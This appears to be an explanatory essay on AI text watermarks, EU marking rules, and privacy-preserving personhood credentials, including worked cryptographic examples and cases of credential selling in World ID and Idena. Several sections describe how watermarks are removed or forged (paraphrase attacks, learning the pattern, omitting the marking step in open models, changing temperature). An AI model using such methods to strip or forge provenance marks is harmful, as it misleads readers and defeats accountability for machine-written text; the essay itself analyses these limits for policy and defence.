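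Suppose the model gives "grey" a 40% probability and "overcast" 60%, and the tournament has a single match between two candidates. The key could assign the scores in four equally likely ways.

| Scores from the key | Chance that the model writes "grey" |
|---|---|
| "grey" 1, "overcast" 0 | 64% |
| "grey" 0, "overcast" 1 | 16% |
| Both 1 | 40% |
| Both 0 | 40% |
| Average | 40% |

In the first row, "grey" wins unless both candidates are "overcast", which happens 36% of the time. Averaged across the rows, each word is chosen exactly as often as under the model's original probabilities. But the winning word has a score of 1 in 62% of cases, compared with 50% in unmarked text, and a detector can pick up this difference over many words.

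If the model gave one of the two words a 99% probability, the 62% would fall to 50.5%, because the two candidates would nearly always be the same word. Sums, computer code and statements of fact therefore carry little of the mark. Anthropic's example is the title of Isaac Newton's *Principia*, in which only "Mathematica" can follow "Principia".

Quality tests support the mathematics. According to Anthropic, Google DeepMind used a watermarked model for part of the traffic to its Gemini chatbot and found no significant difference in how often users gave answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. People who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality either. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that experts have rejected claims that watermarks make AI writing worse. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a coarse measure, and the companies were testing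 their own products, but an unbiased scheme gives little reason to expect worse prose.

### Short, factual and edited text

OpenAI calls its watermark textGrain. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports OpenAI's own test results. With a threshold meant to flag 1% of unmarked passages, the detector caught about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of those of 400 tokens. It did substantially worse on mathematics. When a quarter of the words changed, detection fell to 17%.

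A detector with these results would be of limited use for searching a large forum. Suppose the forum has a million 200-token passages and 1% of them carry the mark. The detector would flag 8,000 marked passages and 9,900 unmarked ones, so only 45% of its flags would be correct. If authors had edited the marked passages and the detector caught only 17% of them, 15% of its flags would be correct. OpenAI could set a stricter threshold, but the detector would then miss more marked passages.

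Editing weakens a watermark so much because the evidence from each word depends on the words before it. In a scheme that uses the four preceding words, replacing one word can spoil the evidence from that word and the four after it. If someone replaces a quarter of the words at random, the chance that a word and the four before it all survive is only 0.75⁵, or 24%. In the favoured-word example, the z of a 200-word text would fall from 4.2 to about 1.0. If the scheme used only one preceding word, the z would fall only to 2.4, but outsiders could learn the pattern more easily.

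Anthropic expects its mark to survive light editing but not a rewrite that replaces every word. Someone who wants to remove a mark can have another model rewrite the text, so the effort of rewriting is not much of a deterrent.

### What a mark is evidence of

If a text matches Claude's key, Claude probably produced or processed it at some point. Anthropic acknowledges that a match cannot show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it.

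Stan (2026) objected in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that the watermark also marks text that Claude has only proofread, which the law exempts. Anthropic's explanation, published the next day, largely answers this objection for light corrections. Only the words that Claude chooses can carry the mark, and a few corrected commas and verbs will usually carry too little of it to detect.

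Translation is a harder case because Claude chooses every word. Someone who writes a comment in Polish and has Claude translate it into English will publish a fully marked text that expresses their own opinion. So even if the false match rate doesn't depend on a writer's first language, the number of true matches can.

Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* warns that readers may treat a watermark as a clear sign of wrongdoing, and that skilled users may escape suspicion more easily once people regard the watermark check as authoritative. Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) similarly argues that the burden falls on people who use the tools properly. Both seem right about online discussion, where a ban on marked text, like one based on text detectors, would mostly catch people who aren't trying to deceive anyone.

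Failing to find a mark shows much less than finding one. AI-written text can go undetected if it is too short or too heavily edited, if it came from an older model, or if another company's model marked it with a different key. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, argues that marks of this type are bound to include both too much and too little.

### Forged marks

A forger tries to make a company's detector flag text that the company's model did not write. The easiest way is to take a watermarked passage and change a few words so that it means something else. A watermark that survives light editing will survive this too, so making a watermark harder to remove also makes this forgery easier.

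A more ambitious forger can learn the pattern itself by sending a watermarked model many prompts and noting which words tend to follow which others. In 2024 Jovanović, Staab and Vechev showed that an attacker who spent less than $50 on this could forge and remove several published watermarks, with an average success rate above 80%. These results do not carry over directly to the systems companies now use, but they show why a watermark's pattern needs to be hard to learn.

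A forged watermark could make a threat look as though Claude wrote it, or make a fake statement from a politician's office look as though the office used AI to write it. Discrediting a comment that somebody has already posted is harder, because the forger cannot change its words.

### Determined attackers and open models

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang et al., 2023) proves that no watermark can resist every attacker if two assumptions hold. First, the attacker must be able to judge whether a text is still a good response to the prompt. Second, the attacker must be able to make small changes that often preserve quality, and a long series of these changes must be able to turn one good response into practically any other.

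The attack follows from the assumptions. The attacker changes a phrase, keeps the change if the text is still good, and repeats. After enough steps, the result is close to a random good response and almost unrelated to the original. A detector that flagged it would also flag many good responses that never carried the mark. The attacker doesn't need the key or a model as capable as the one that wrote the text. Zhang and colleagues used this method to remove three published text watermarks with little loss of quality.

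The second assumption is more doubtful. Small edits may be unable to turn a long, tightly argued essay into a quite different one without producing nonsense along the way. But the assumption is fairly plausible for a short political comment, which people can phrase in many ways. The attack also takes many steps, so it is more work than publishing the first draft. The proof doesn't apply to people who don't try to remove a watermark, and a watermark can still work well on their text.

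Many operators will have no watermark to remove. Google has released SynthID Text as open-source software that developers can add to their own models. It adjusts the next-token probabilities in a separate step after the model calculates them, so anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave that step out.

Christ, Gunn and colleagues built a mark into the model's parameters, so that it appears in the text without a separate step. They proved that users cannot remove the mark, under certain assumptions about what users know. Even if such marks work in practice, they can only affect future models, because people already have copies of capable models without them and no company can recall those copies.

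### What European law requires

Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, and on 2 December for systems already on the market, according to the European Commission's web page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Other parts of Article 50 deal with disclosing chatbots and labelling published text.

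The Act does not say which method to use. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), published in June, fills in the details for companies that choose to sign it. It requires an imperceptible watermark in ordinary text longer than 200 tokens and exempts very short text. Many forum comments have fewer than 150 words (about 200 tokens), so the rule does little to identify a bot that writes only brief replies.

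A platform could partly overcome this by checking an account's posts together. In the favoured-word example, a single marked post of 25 words has a z of 1.5, but ten such posts together would have a z of about 4.7. The combined score would be a little lower in practice, because the first few words of each post lack the context that the detector needs. The method works only if the same provider's model wrote most of the posts and the platform has access to that provider's detector.

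Signatories also have to test whether their marks survive paraphrasing, translation and deliberate attacks. No recognised benchmarks exist yet, so each company uses its own. The law requires marks to be robust only as far as technically feasible, which makes it hard to say how weak a watermark would have to be to break the law.

About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July. By 18 November the European Commission listed 266, of which 103 had signed the section on marking. Those 103 include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Amazon, xAI or the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek. Companies that have not signed must still obey the law and find their own way to show that they do. According to Verfassungsblog (2026), companies that follow the code could expect to be presumed compliant if the Commission approved it, and the Commission has since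 done so. The presumption cannot be absolute, because under the code adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

### What the companies mark

Google was the first large company to watermark its models' text. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind open-sources AI text watermarking for Gemini* reports that Google built SynthID into the Gemini app and website. Google has marked Gemini's text since 2024, and ACS's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text* says that it now marks most of the text its models generate.

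OpenAI had a watermark for years without using it. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* quotes an August 2024 *Wall Street Journal* report that the tool had been ready for about a year while the company debated whether to release it. One insider told the newspaper that releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button."

On 12 August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* that marking had begun. Two days later, Anthropic wrote that future models would carry the mark and older ones would follow over the coming months. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks. Anthropic applies the watermarks worldwide because it has no durable way to limit them to one region.

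OpenAI announced a narrower plan on 5 October. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, the company describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that OpenAI would start watermarking text for eligible EU users over the following weeks and had not decided whether to extend the mark to everyone.

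| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Method | A version of SynthID-Text | textGrain |
| Text from the company's own apps | Marked worldwide | Marked for eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU |
| Text that developers get through the API | Marked, though six older models may lose the mark at some settings | Marked only if the developer opts in, for select models |
| Who can use the detector | Eligible organisations and selected businesses | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

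The API, the connection through which other programs use a model, matters most for language agents because an operator would normally use it to run many accounts. With OpenAI's models, the operator can leave the watermark off. Developers who offer AI products in the EU may have their own duty to mark text, but someone running a covert influence campaign is unlikely to comply. Claude's mark is harder to avoid, but on the six older Claude models an operator can change the "temperature", which controls how random the word choices are, and the text may then lack a reliable mark.

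### Who can run the check

Companies have good reasons to keep their detectors private. With unlimited access, an attacker could edit a text until the mark disappeared, or adjust a forgery until it passed. OpenAI's stated reason is that its detector could miss watermarks or give false positives, which the public might misread.

The code generally requires companies to provide free public detectors, but until more reliable methods exist, it lets them restrict detectors for ordinary text to verified experts. The listed experts include regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups. Forum moderators are not on the list, although the code encourages companies to make detection available within online platforms. A volunteer moderator who suspects a member is a bot will therefore usually have no way to check for a watermark.

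Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, criticises the result as transparency for machines only, since a person reading marked text learns nothing from the watermark. Little had changed when the transition period ended. Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, reported on 2 December that large companies were struggling to let people check text. Aaronson told Byrne that he was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

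Someone with access to one company's detector can still test only for that company's mark. The code requires signatories to make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027. They can route queries to the right detector, add a public signal to the text that identifies which detector to use, or run a shared service.

A shared service would have to take care with false positives. If it ran ten detectors on every text and each wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked texts, the service would wrongly flag nearly 10% of unmarked texts. Stricter thresholds would lower this rate, but reliable detection would then need longer texts, and it already needs more text than most people write in a forum reply.

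## How can people prove they are human without saying who they are?

Text detectors and watermarks are ways to identify machine-written text. A website could check the person instead, most crudely by making everyone upload a passport. That would keep out many bots, but it would also reveal users' identities to every site. People who write about an illness, a violent partner or a government they fear would have good reason to stay away.

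Personhood credentials are supposed to avoid this problem. The issuer, such as a government office, certifies only that it believes the holder is a real person. Adler and colleagues set two requirements:

- **One credential per person per issuer.** The issuer checks at enrolment whether the person already has one. Credentials also expire, or holders have to re-authenticate from time to time, which limits the damage from theft and transfer.
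- **Unlinkable pseudonyms.** The holder has a separate, stable identity on each service. Nobody can connect these identities to each other or to the holder's name, even if the issuer and all the services pool their records.

Either requirement is fairly easy to meet alone. Estonia's national ID card lets citizens sign contracts online but reveals who is signing. An ordinary forum account can hide its owner's name, but one person can open fifty of them.

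Meeting both requirements would also help newcomers. When anyone can get a new name for free, a community has to distrust every newcomer, who might be someone it has banned. According to *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026), Friedman and Resnick showed that pseudonyms could avoid this problem if they were free but impossible to replace.

### Where the idea came from

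The privacy half of the idea dates from the 1980s, when the cryptographer David Chaum proposed anonymous credentials. These let people prove one fact about themselves, such as being over 18, without revealing anything else. Chaum explained one of the main tools, the blind signature, by comparing it to signing an envelope lined with carbon paper. An official signs the outside, and the carbon copies the signature onto a slip inside that the official can't see. When someone later presents the slip, the official can recognise the signature but can't tell whose envelope it came from.

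An anonymous credential does not by itself stop one person from collecting a hundred of them. In 2008, Bryan Ford and Jacob Strauss suggested a low-tech solution called a "pseudonym party". Everyone who wants a pseudonym gathers at the same time, and each person leaves with one token. Because nobody can be in two places at once, the organisers can limit each person to one token without asking for names.

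In 2017 Maria Borge, Ford and colleagues applied this idea to cryptocurrencies and called it "proof of personhood", in contrast to "proof of work" and "proof of stake", which give people influence according to their computing power or holdings. *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies* (2025) describes two later currencies, PopCoin and Encointer, that hand out tokens at physical gatherings. Both pay users a kind of basic income, so anyone who passes as two people gets paid twice.

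Adler and colleagues chose the new term "personhood credential" because proof-of-personhood systems often try to give each human a single worldwide identity, sometimes using biometrics. A personhood credential can be local, and its issuer doesn't have to scan anyone's body.

### One protocol, step by step

Designs differ, but many follow roughly the same pattern. Suppose Ines wants to join two forums, one where residents argue about planning decisions and another for people who are trying to stop drinking. She first enrols with an issuer:

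1. Ines visits the issuer's office with an identity document. A clerk checks that it is hers and that she has not enrolled before.
2. Her phone picks a very large random number, the secret *s*, which it never sends to anyone.
3. The phone sends the issuer a sealed version of *s*, called a commitment. The commitment hides the number but prevents her from swapping it for another later.
4. The issuer signs the commitment without seeing *s* and records that Ines has enrolled. Her phone now holds a valid signature on *s*.

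She can then join a forum without returning to the issuer:

1. The phone calculates a number *h* from the forum's name.
2. It calculates a tag, *t* = *h*ˢ, and sends it to the forum.
3. It also sends a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces the forum that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is "I know a number that the issuer has signed, and this tag was calculated from it".
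4. The forum's software checks the proof against the issuer's public key and looks for the tag among those of existing members. If the tag is new, Ines gets an account.

Real systems usually do this arithmetic with points on an elliptic curve, where it is easy to calculate *h*ˢ but extremely hard to work backwards to *s*. The same steps work with small numbers if we replace every result with its remainder after division by 23. Suppose Ines's secret is 7, the planning forum's number is 3 and the support forum's number is 4.

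| Ines tries to join | Calculation | Tag (remainder) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning forum | 3⁷ = 2,187 | 2 | New account |
| Support forum | 4⁷ = 16,384 | 8 | New account |
| Planning forum again | 3⁷ = 2,187 | 2 | Refused: tag already in use |

A new email address would not help her open the second account, because the tag depends only on her secret and the forum's name. If the planning forum bans her, it can keep the tag and use it to refuse her if she applies again.

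If the two forums compare their member lists, one has the tag 2 and the other has the tag 8. To show that these tags belong to the same person, the forums would in effect have to find that person's secret. They could try all 11 possible secrets in this small example, but a real system has about 2²⁵⁶, far too many to try.

The secret has to be random for the same reason. If the phone instead scrambled Ines's passport number with the forum's name, anyone could find her number by trying all one billion nine-digit possibilities on an ordinary computer.

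### How the phone proves that it knows the secret

The planning forum must also check that Ines's phone knows the number behind tag 2, because otherwise she could make up tags. A method by the cryptographer Claus Schnorr does this in four steps:

1. The phone picks a new random number, say 4, and sends 3⁴ = 81, which leaves a remainder of 12.
2. The forum replies with a random challenge, say 5.
3. The phone calculates 4 + 5 × 7 = 39. Powers of 3 repeat every 11 steps in this arithmetic, so it divides by 11 and sends the remainder, 6.
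4. The forum compares 3⁶ with 12 × 2⁵. Both leave a remainder of 16, so the phone passes.

In general, if the random number is *r* and the challenge is *c*, the phone sends *r* + *cs*, and the check works because

*h*^(*r* + *cs*) = *h*^*r* × (*h*^*s*)^*c*

An impostor who doesn't know the secret can prepare a first message that will pass for one particular challenge, but has only a 1 in 11 chance of guessing which challenge the forum will send. With realistically large numbers, the chance is negligible. Someone who could answer two different challenges to the same first message could subtract one answer from the other and work out *s*, so they effectively knew it already.

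The forum learns nothing about the secret number, 7, from the exchange. Anyone who knew the challenge beforehand could produce a convincing record of the exchange without the secret, by picking an answer first and then calculating an opening message to fit it.

The full proof similarly shows that Ines has the issuer's signature. Her phone never reveals the signature, because the issuer might recognise it. Both parts of the proof use the same *s*, so Ines can't combine a real signature with an invented tag.

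A forum could allow each member three accounts by including a number from 1 to 3 in the name used to calculate the tag. Other designs don't use a tag. *Clear Human Web* (2026) proposes that websites receive anonymous tokens, with a limit on how many a person can use on each site in a given period. The site can track less this way, but it can't tell from the tokens whether a visitor has been there before. That would suit a news site better than a forum that needs to keep banned members out.

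The mathematics protects only the credential. If Ines enrols at 10:00 and joins the support forum at 10:01, the issuer and the forum might guess from the times that she is the same person. They could also compare internet addresses, and members are easier to identify if the issuer has only twelve of them. If she writes about the same street in the same style on both forums, a neighbour may recognise her.

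A lost phone is a problem too. If the issuer lets Ines create a new secret, all her tags change, and she can open a second account on each forum. If it refuses, she loses access. She could keep a backup of the old secret, but she could also give that backup to somebody else.

### What each root of trust can guarantee

The cryptography prevents Ines from using one credential as if it were two, but it can't detect whether the issuer gave her two. Preventing that depends on the *root of trust*, the evidence the issuer uses to decide who is a person and who has already enrolled.

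| Root of trust | How the issuer looks for duplicates | What it can guarantee | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government document | Checks whether the document or tax number has been used | About one credential per registered person in that country | People with two nationalities, forged papers, and people the state invents |
| Biometrics | Compares a new scan with every earlier one | About one per body, potentially across borders | Errors, which matter more as membership grows |
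| Vouching by acquaintances | Looks at who vouches for whom | A limit on the number of fake members, but not one per person | A person with two circles of friends, and fakes who win real people's trust |
| Simultaneous gatherings | Gives each person present one token | One per person per event | Everyone has to attend, at the same time |

If people use government documents to prove they are human, states have already done most of the identity checking. According to *Clear Human Web*, the designers of SybilGuard, a defence based on social networks, acknowledged that an authority could easily control Sybil attacks by tying credentials to government-issued numbers. But they objected that it is hard to establish one authority that every user in the world trusts, and that people are reluctant to hand over sensitive information. *Clear Human Web* answers both objections by making EU member states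 the issuers, so the sensitive information stays with the state and websites never receive it.

A dishonest government can still create ten thousand sockpuppets by signing ten thousand secrets for people who don't exist. Forums couldn't identify these accounts from their credentials, because the proofs reveal only that the issuer signed something. Other issuers could cheat in the same way, but governments have run influence campaigns before and have an obvious motive. A forum that accepts a credential is therefore trusting the issuer's honesty as well as its checks.

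Biometrics could detect someone who enrols in two countries under two names. The best-known system of this type is World ID, which ties one credential to one body. But each newcomer must be compared with everyone already enrolled, so the chance of a false match grows with enrolment. If 10 million people have enrolled and there is a 1 in 10 million chance that two different people's scans match by accident, a newcomer would have a 63% chance of being wrongly refused. Cutting that chance to about 1 in 1,000 would require an error rate of 1 in 10 billion per comparison. The issuer could demand a closer match before refusing anyone, but it would then miss more people who are enrolling twice.

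People can show they are human by having others vouch for them, without identity documents or biometric scans. In Duniter, a system for creating cryptocurrencies, existing members certify new members, and the software applies rules about how the certifications must connect and when they count. Defences such as SybilGuard assume that real people are well connected to each other and that fake members have few links to them. Even if fifty fake members all vouch for each other, they still have only a few links to real people, and the software extends little trust across those links.

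That assumption was already imperfect. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* cites work by Schoenebeck and colleagues showing that attacks at the edge of a network, where real members also have few links, can defeat some of these methods. Language agents probably weaken it further, because an agent can keep up friendly conversation online for months. Vouching seems much safer when members may vouch only for people they have met in person.

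### Several issuers, several credentials

Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers, so that people can choose one they trust and no single organisation controls who can take part. But having several issuers weakens the limit on accounts. If a forum accepts credentials from five issuers, Ines can enrol with all five, receive five secrets and open five accounts. Her tags will not match, and the privacy guarantee prevents the issuers from working out together which ones are hers.

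The limit is still useful, because running fifty accounts would take the credentials of at least ten people, whereas now it takes only fifty cheap phone verifications. A forum that needs exactly one vote per person could accept credentials from only one issuer, but that would exclude anyone who cannot or will not enrol there. Forums have to choose between allowing some duplicates and excluding some people, and a few duplicates matter less in a discussion forum than in a binding poll.

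### What a valid proof doesn't show

A valid proof shows that someone had access to a credential an issuer had granted, but not who typed the words. Ines could let an agent write all her posts, or a thief could be using her phone. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that the guarantee holds only as far as people cannot resell or share their credentials and automated agents cannot generate them. The cryptography can't enforce the ban on sharing, because a forum can't tell whether Ines or somebody else is holding her phone.

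A credential also doesn't show that its holder is honest or independent. A paid lobbyist is a person and can get one as easily as anybody else.

Allowing only one account per person also doesn't guarantee equal influence. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* distinguishes between limiting admission and limiting how much influence someone can build up afterwards. A single verified member could use an agent to post 500 comments a day. The forum can limit posts per credential, which would be ineffective if members could open more accounts.

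A missing credential is weak evidence that an account is a bot. The account may belong to a person who distrusts the issuer or has never heard of the scheme.

### Can AI pass as a person offline?

Adler and colleagues base their case on the claim that AI cannot convincingly mimic a person offline or break the most advanced cryptography.

The premise about offline mimicry still looks sound if an issuer meets applicants face to face, because a language agent cannot turn up in person at an office or a pseudonym party. But the premise does not cover applicants who enrol from home with a selfie and a photograph of a driving licence. Adler and colleagues themselves warned in 2024 that AI tools could fake these pictures, and that video calls might not stay safe for long.

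An issuer can still enrol people remotely if it relies on an earlier in-person check. For instance, a passport office may have checked the applicant in person, and the passport's chip can carry the result in a form that is hard to forge. The credential is then only as reliable as the check behind the passport. Even if an in-person check keeps out AI agents, their operators can still pay people to enrol.

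### Can AI break the cryptography?

The other premise rested on the fact that nobody, human or AI, knew an efficient way to solve certain mathematical problems. The premise was reasonable in 2024, but AI has since found flaws in a range of cryptography, and the findings of late 2026 come close to the schemes that credentials use.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use.

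Anthropic's papers of 30 November did not break today's credentials either. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one of the four papers described new ways for a quantum computer to attack ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards meant to resist such attacks. The attack would still need more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three papers supported the security of the lattice mathematics behind both standards.

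More serious announcements followed. On 5 December, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithm and saw no immediate threat to the public, but they now plan to replace their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

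*AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that the weakness is in elliptic curve cryptography and can be exploited without a quantum computer. The newspaper's sources said it affects only a "weaker version", and its severity is unknown. *Buterin duda de la criptografía de validadores de Ethereum* (Maldonado, 2026) reports that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has since extended an Ethereum Foundation warning to a curve called BLS12-381.

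This matters for personhood credentials because BBS signatures, a leading scheme for anonymous credentials, normally use BLS12-381. The 2024 paper assumed that AI could not break the cryptography, and that assumption is no longer safe. However, Buterin's warning is not evidence that anyone has broken the curve, and nobody has publicly shown an attack on a credential scheme.

If someone broke the curve, they could work out the issuer's private signing key from its public key and sign as many made-up secrets as they liked, each of which would pass as a real person's. The forum could not tell forged members from real ones by their proofs, so the issuer would have to replace its key and give everyone a new credential.

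The effect on privacy would depend on how the system calculates its tags. With the *h*ˢ tags described above, the attacker could recover Ines's secret from her planning-forum tag, calculate her tag for the support forum and look it up there. Some systems instead scramble the secret and the forum's name with a hash function, a one-way calculation that doesn't rely on elliptic curves. Those tags would probably stay unlinkable even if the attacker could break the elliptic curve.

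Moving to new cryptography is harder for credentials than for ordinary websites. The joint statement says that the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards set by NIST, the American standards agency. Those standards cover encryption keys and ordinary signatures but don't include a ready-made way to prove that someone holds a signature without showing it. Researchers have built such proofs from lattices and from hash functions, but these are newer and usually larger.

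Researchers have also had less time to find mistakes in newer designs. Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to look for flaws in published constructions, many of them based on lattices, and found eight that failed at their stated settings or did not meet their claims. One was a commitment, the kind of sealed number that Ines's phone sends at enrolment, and it could be opened to show any message. In each case the error was in what researchers had built on the underlying hard problem, which remained unbroken.

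Programmers can also make mistakes when implementing a sound design. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) describes an error that an AI auditor found in a library for OpenVM, a system for producing proofs about computations. The error let a dishonest user fake the result of a pairing check, a calculation on elliptic curves that BBS and many similar schemes use to verify signatures. It affected only programs that used the library, and OpenVM's developers fixed it. Similar audits can help issuers find mistakes before attackers exploit them.

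An issuer can recover from forged credentials by replacing its keys, with some effort, but new keys cannot restore privacy. Anyone who saved the *h*ˢ tags from two forums could match them years later, once they can break the elliptic curve cryptography.

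## What goes wrong with proofs of personhood in practice?

The biometric system World ID comes from a company that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman co-founded in 2019. It launched in July 2023 as Worldcoin. According to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026), the company counted about 17.9 million sign-ups in April 2026. These seem to be people who had their eyes scanned. Eightco (2026), a World investor, reported in July that the company had scanned more than 18 million of the 39 million people who had joined its wider network.

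World ID and a much smaller system called Idena provide most of the evidence about what happens to proofs of personhood once people have a reason to cheat.

### How World ID works

To enrol, people look into an Orb, a basketball-sized device with infrared cameras. It converts the iris pattern into a string of letters and numbers called an iris code, which World compares with the codes of everyone who enrolled earlier. According to a copy of the project's white paper from World DAO, the Orb itself checks that a human is in front of it, so the issuer need not save any images. New users could also claim some of World's cryptocurrency, WLD.

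World at first kept the iris codes in a database. In May 2024 it began splitting each code into shares for different organisations to hold. By 2025 the holders included UC Berkeley and the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, according to DL News' *Sam Altman’s World pauses operations in Germany as company overhauls iris-scanning stations*. A simple version of this technique could hide the number 7 by giving one organisation a random number, say 52, and another −45. The two numbers add up to 7, but neither organisation can work that out from its own number. More elaborate versions let the organisations check whether two codes match without reassembling either.

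Each service that uses World ID chooses whether to require a selfie, a government document or an Orb scan, so "Verified with World ID" can mean quite different levels of proof. Tinder's badge requires an Orb scan but is optional, according to Mobile ID World's *World ID Verified-Human Badge Goes Global on Tinder* (2026). Zoom plans to use World ID against deepfakes on video calls, and DocuSign is testing it for signatures.

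### What data protection authorities ordered

Spain's data protection agency suspended World's scanning in March 2024. According to the law firm Letslaw, the agency found that World had explained its data processing poorly, collected data from minors and prevented users from withdrawing consent. A Spanish court upheld the suspension, and in June World made a binding commitment to stay out of Spain. Portugal also suspended World in March after complaints about minors, but World resumed there in 2025.

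The main European case is in Bavaria, where World has its European subsidiary. In a December 2024 decision, the Bavarian data protection authority, BayLDA (2025), reprimanded World for storing iris codes as plain text for almost ten months. It ordered World to delete the codes and shares collected up to then, get explicit consent for future ones, and give people a way to have their data erased. The penalties for ignoring the orders add up to €440,000.

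These orders take effect only once they are final, and World has appealed. World says it has already deleted the codes, and that the shares are not personal data because nobody can trace them to a person. BayLDA's president, Michael Will, told DL News he would accept this if World could guarantee that nobody could ever put the shares back together. In 2025, he expected the first hearing in about a year. World had already paused its Orbs in Germany to update them.

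The right to erasure is a harder problem than secure storage, because World needs the old codes to recognise people who enrol twice. World told BayLDA that relying on consent would "fatally defeat the purpose of the World-ID system". That seems too strong, because World could cancel a person's credential when it deletes their code, so that nobody would hold two at once. But someone who then enrolled again would have new tags and could return to a forum that had banned them.

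### Do public systems offer an alternative?

Adler and colleagues mention two public projects with similar aims, the European Union's digital identity wallet and British Columbia's Person Credential. Neither currently offers everything a personhood credential should.

EU law requires member states to offer their citizens a digital wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet will hold official documents on a phone and let people show a website only the facts it needs, such as being over 18. The law also provides for pseudonyms, but a pseudonym does not show that its owner has only one account on a site, and the law does not require a limit of one pseudonym per person. A member state could add a personhood credential to its wallet, as *Clear Human Web* proposes.

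British Columbia's credential uses identity details that the province has already checked. Holders can prove some of these details and keep others hidden, so a website can confirm that a user is a real resident without learning which one. But a resident whose name is hidden can still open a second account unless the system includes something like the tags described earlier.

### Selling and renting credentials

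People have sold World IDs almost from the start.

| Where and when | What people sold | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| Cambodia, Kenya and elsewhere, to buyers in China, 2023 | Verified World IDs | From $30 |
| Berlin, spring 2024 | A scan, and the phone with the new account on it | Up to €50 |
| Singapore, 2024 | New accounts and their tokens | About $45, presumably Singapore dollars |
| Online, 2026 | "Verified accounts" | From $0.50 |

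The first row comes from Gizmodo's *OpenAI Founder’s Worldcoin Reportedly Perpetuates Black Market for Iris Data*. World, which had about 1.7 million users at the time, told Gizmodo that it knew of "a few hundred instances".

The Berlin trade was probably larger. DL News' *Worldcoin’s eyeball-scanning stations were gamed by hustlers who exploited the homeless* describes groups who gave homeless people, refugees and drug users a cheap phone, sent them to an Orb and then took the phone back. DL News estimates that one group collected 95,000 WLD in two months. At 13 WLD per new user, that is about 7,300 people, though the estimate depends on one person's guess at the group's share of the trade.

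In Singapore, migrant workers queued to be scanned on the instructions of "agents", according to The Star's *Seven under Singapore police probe for allegedly buying and selling Worldcoin accounts* (2024). Police arrested five people and seized more than 200 phones, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Men And One Woman Arrested For Suspected Involvement* (2024). They made the arrests under a law on unlicensed payment services because the Worldcoin accounts came with tokens.

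The $0.50 price is the least reliable. It comes from a screenshot posted by cryptocurrency investigator ZachXBT in April 2026 and described in Traders Union's *ZachXBT compares Worldcoin model to FTX tactics*. The accounts may have had only a selfie check.

The Berlin and Singapore cases show that many people will give up a credential for a day's spending money, especially if they have no other use for the credential. But the buyers seem to have wanted the tokens, which in Berlin were worth $100 or more per person, so these cases don't show that bot operators were buying credentials, or what they would pay.

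World responded by adding a *liveness check*, a test that a living person is present at that moment. The Orb photographs each new user's face and stores the picture on their phone, and the app can later check the face of whoever is using it against that picture. This should stop a buyer who takes the phone, but not one who pays the original user to look into the camera for each check.

Idena's history suggests that operators will do that. Idena is a cryptocurrency network that verified people without documents or biometrics. Every one to three weeks, all members had two minutes to solve six picture puzzles at the same time. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) covers the network from August 2019 to May 2022, when bots could not solve the puzzles and hardly anyone could keep up more than one account.

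Idena had also made accounts risky to buy. It locked 20% of what each account earned, and anyone with the account's secret key could withdraw that money, which closed the account. A seller who kept a copy of the key could take the buyer's payment and then empty the account.

So operators recruited people instead, kept the keys to their accounts, and had them come back for every round of puzzles. Each round earned $2 to $14 for about half an hour's work, and the members received at most part of that. By May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least 40% of the network's accounts, and three of them controlled about 19%. One Indonesian operator had more than 1,400 paid accounts, and an operator in Egypt used children.

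Ohlhaver and colleagues inferred who controlled the accounts from payment records, which showed supposedly separate members acting at the same time and sending their earnings to the same place. Some members may have understood and accepted this, which matters for judging whether the operators exploited them. Either way, an operator would control hundreds of accounts in an online vote or debate.

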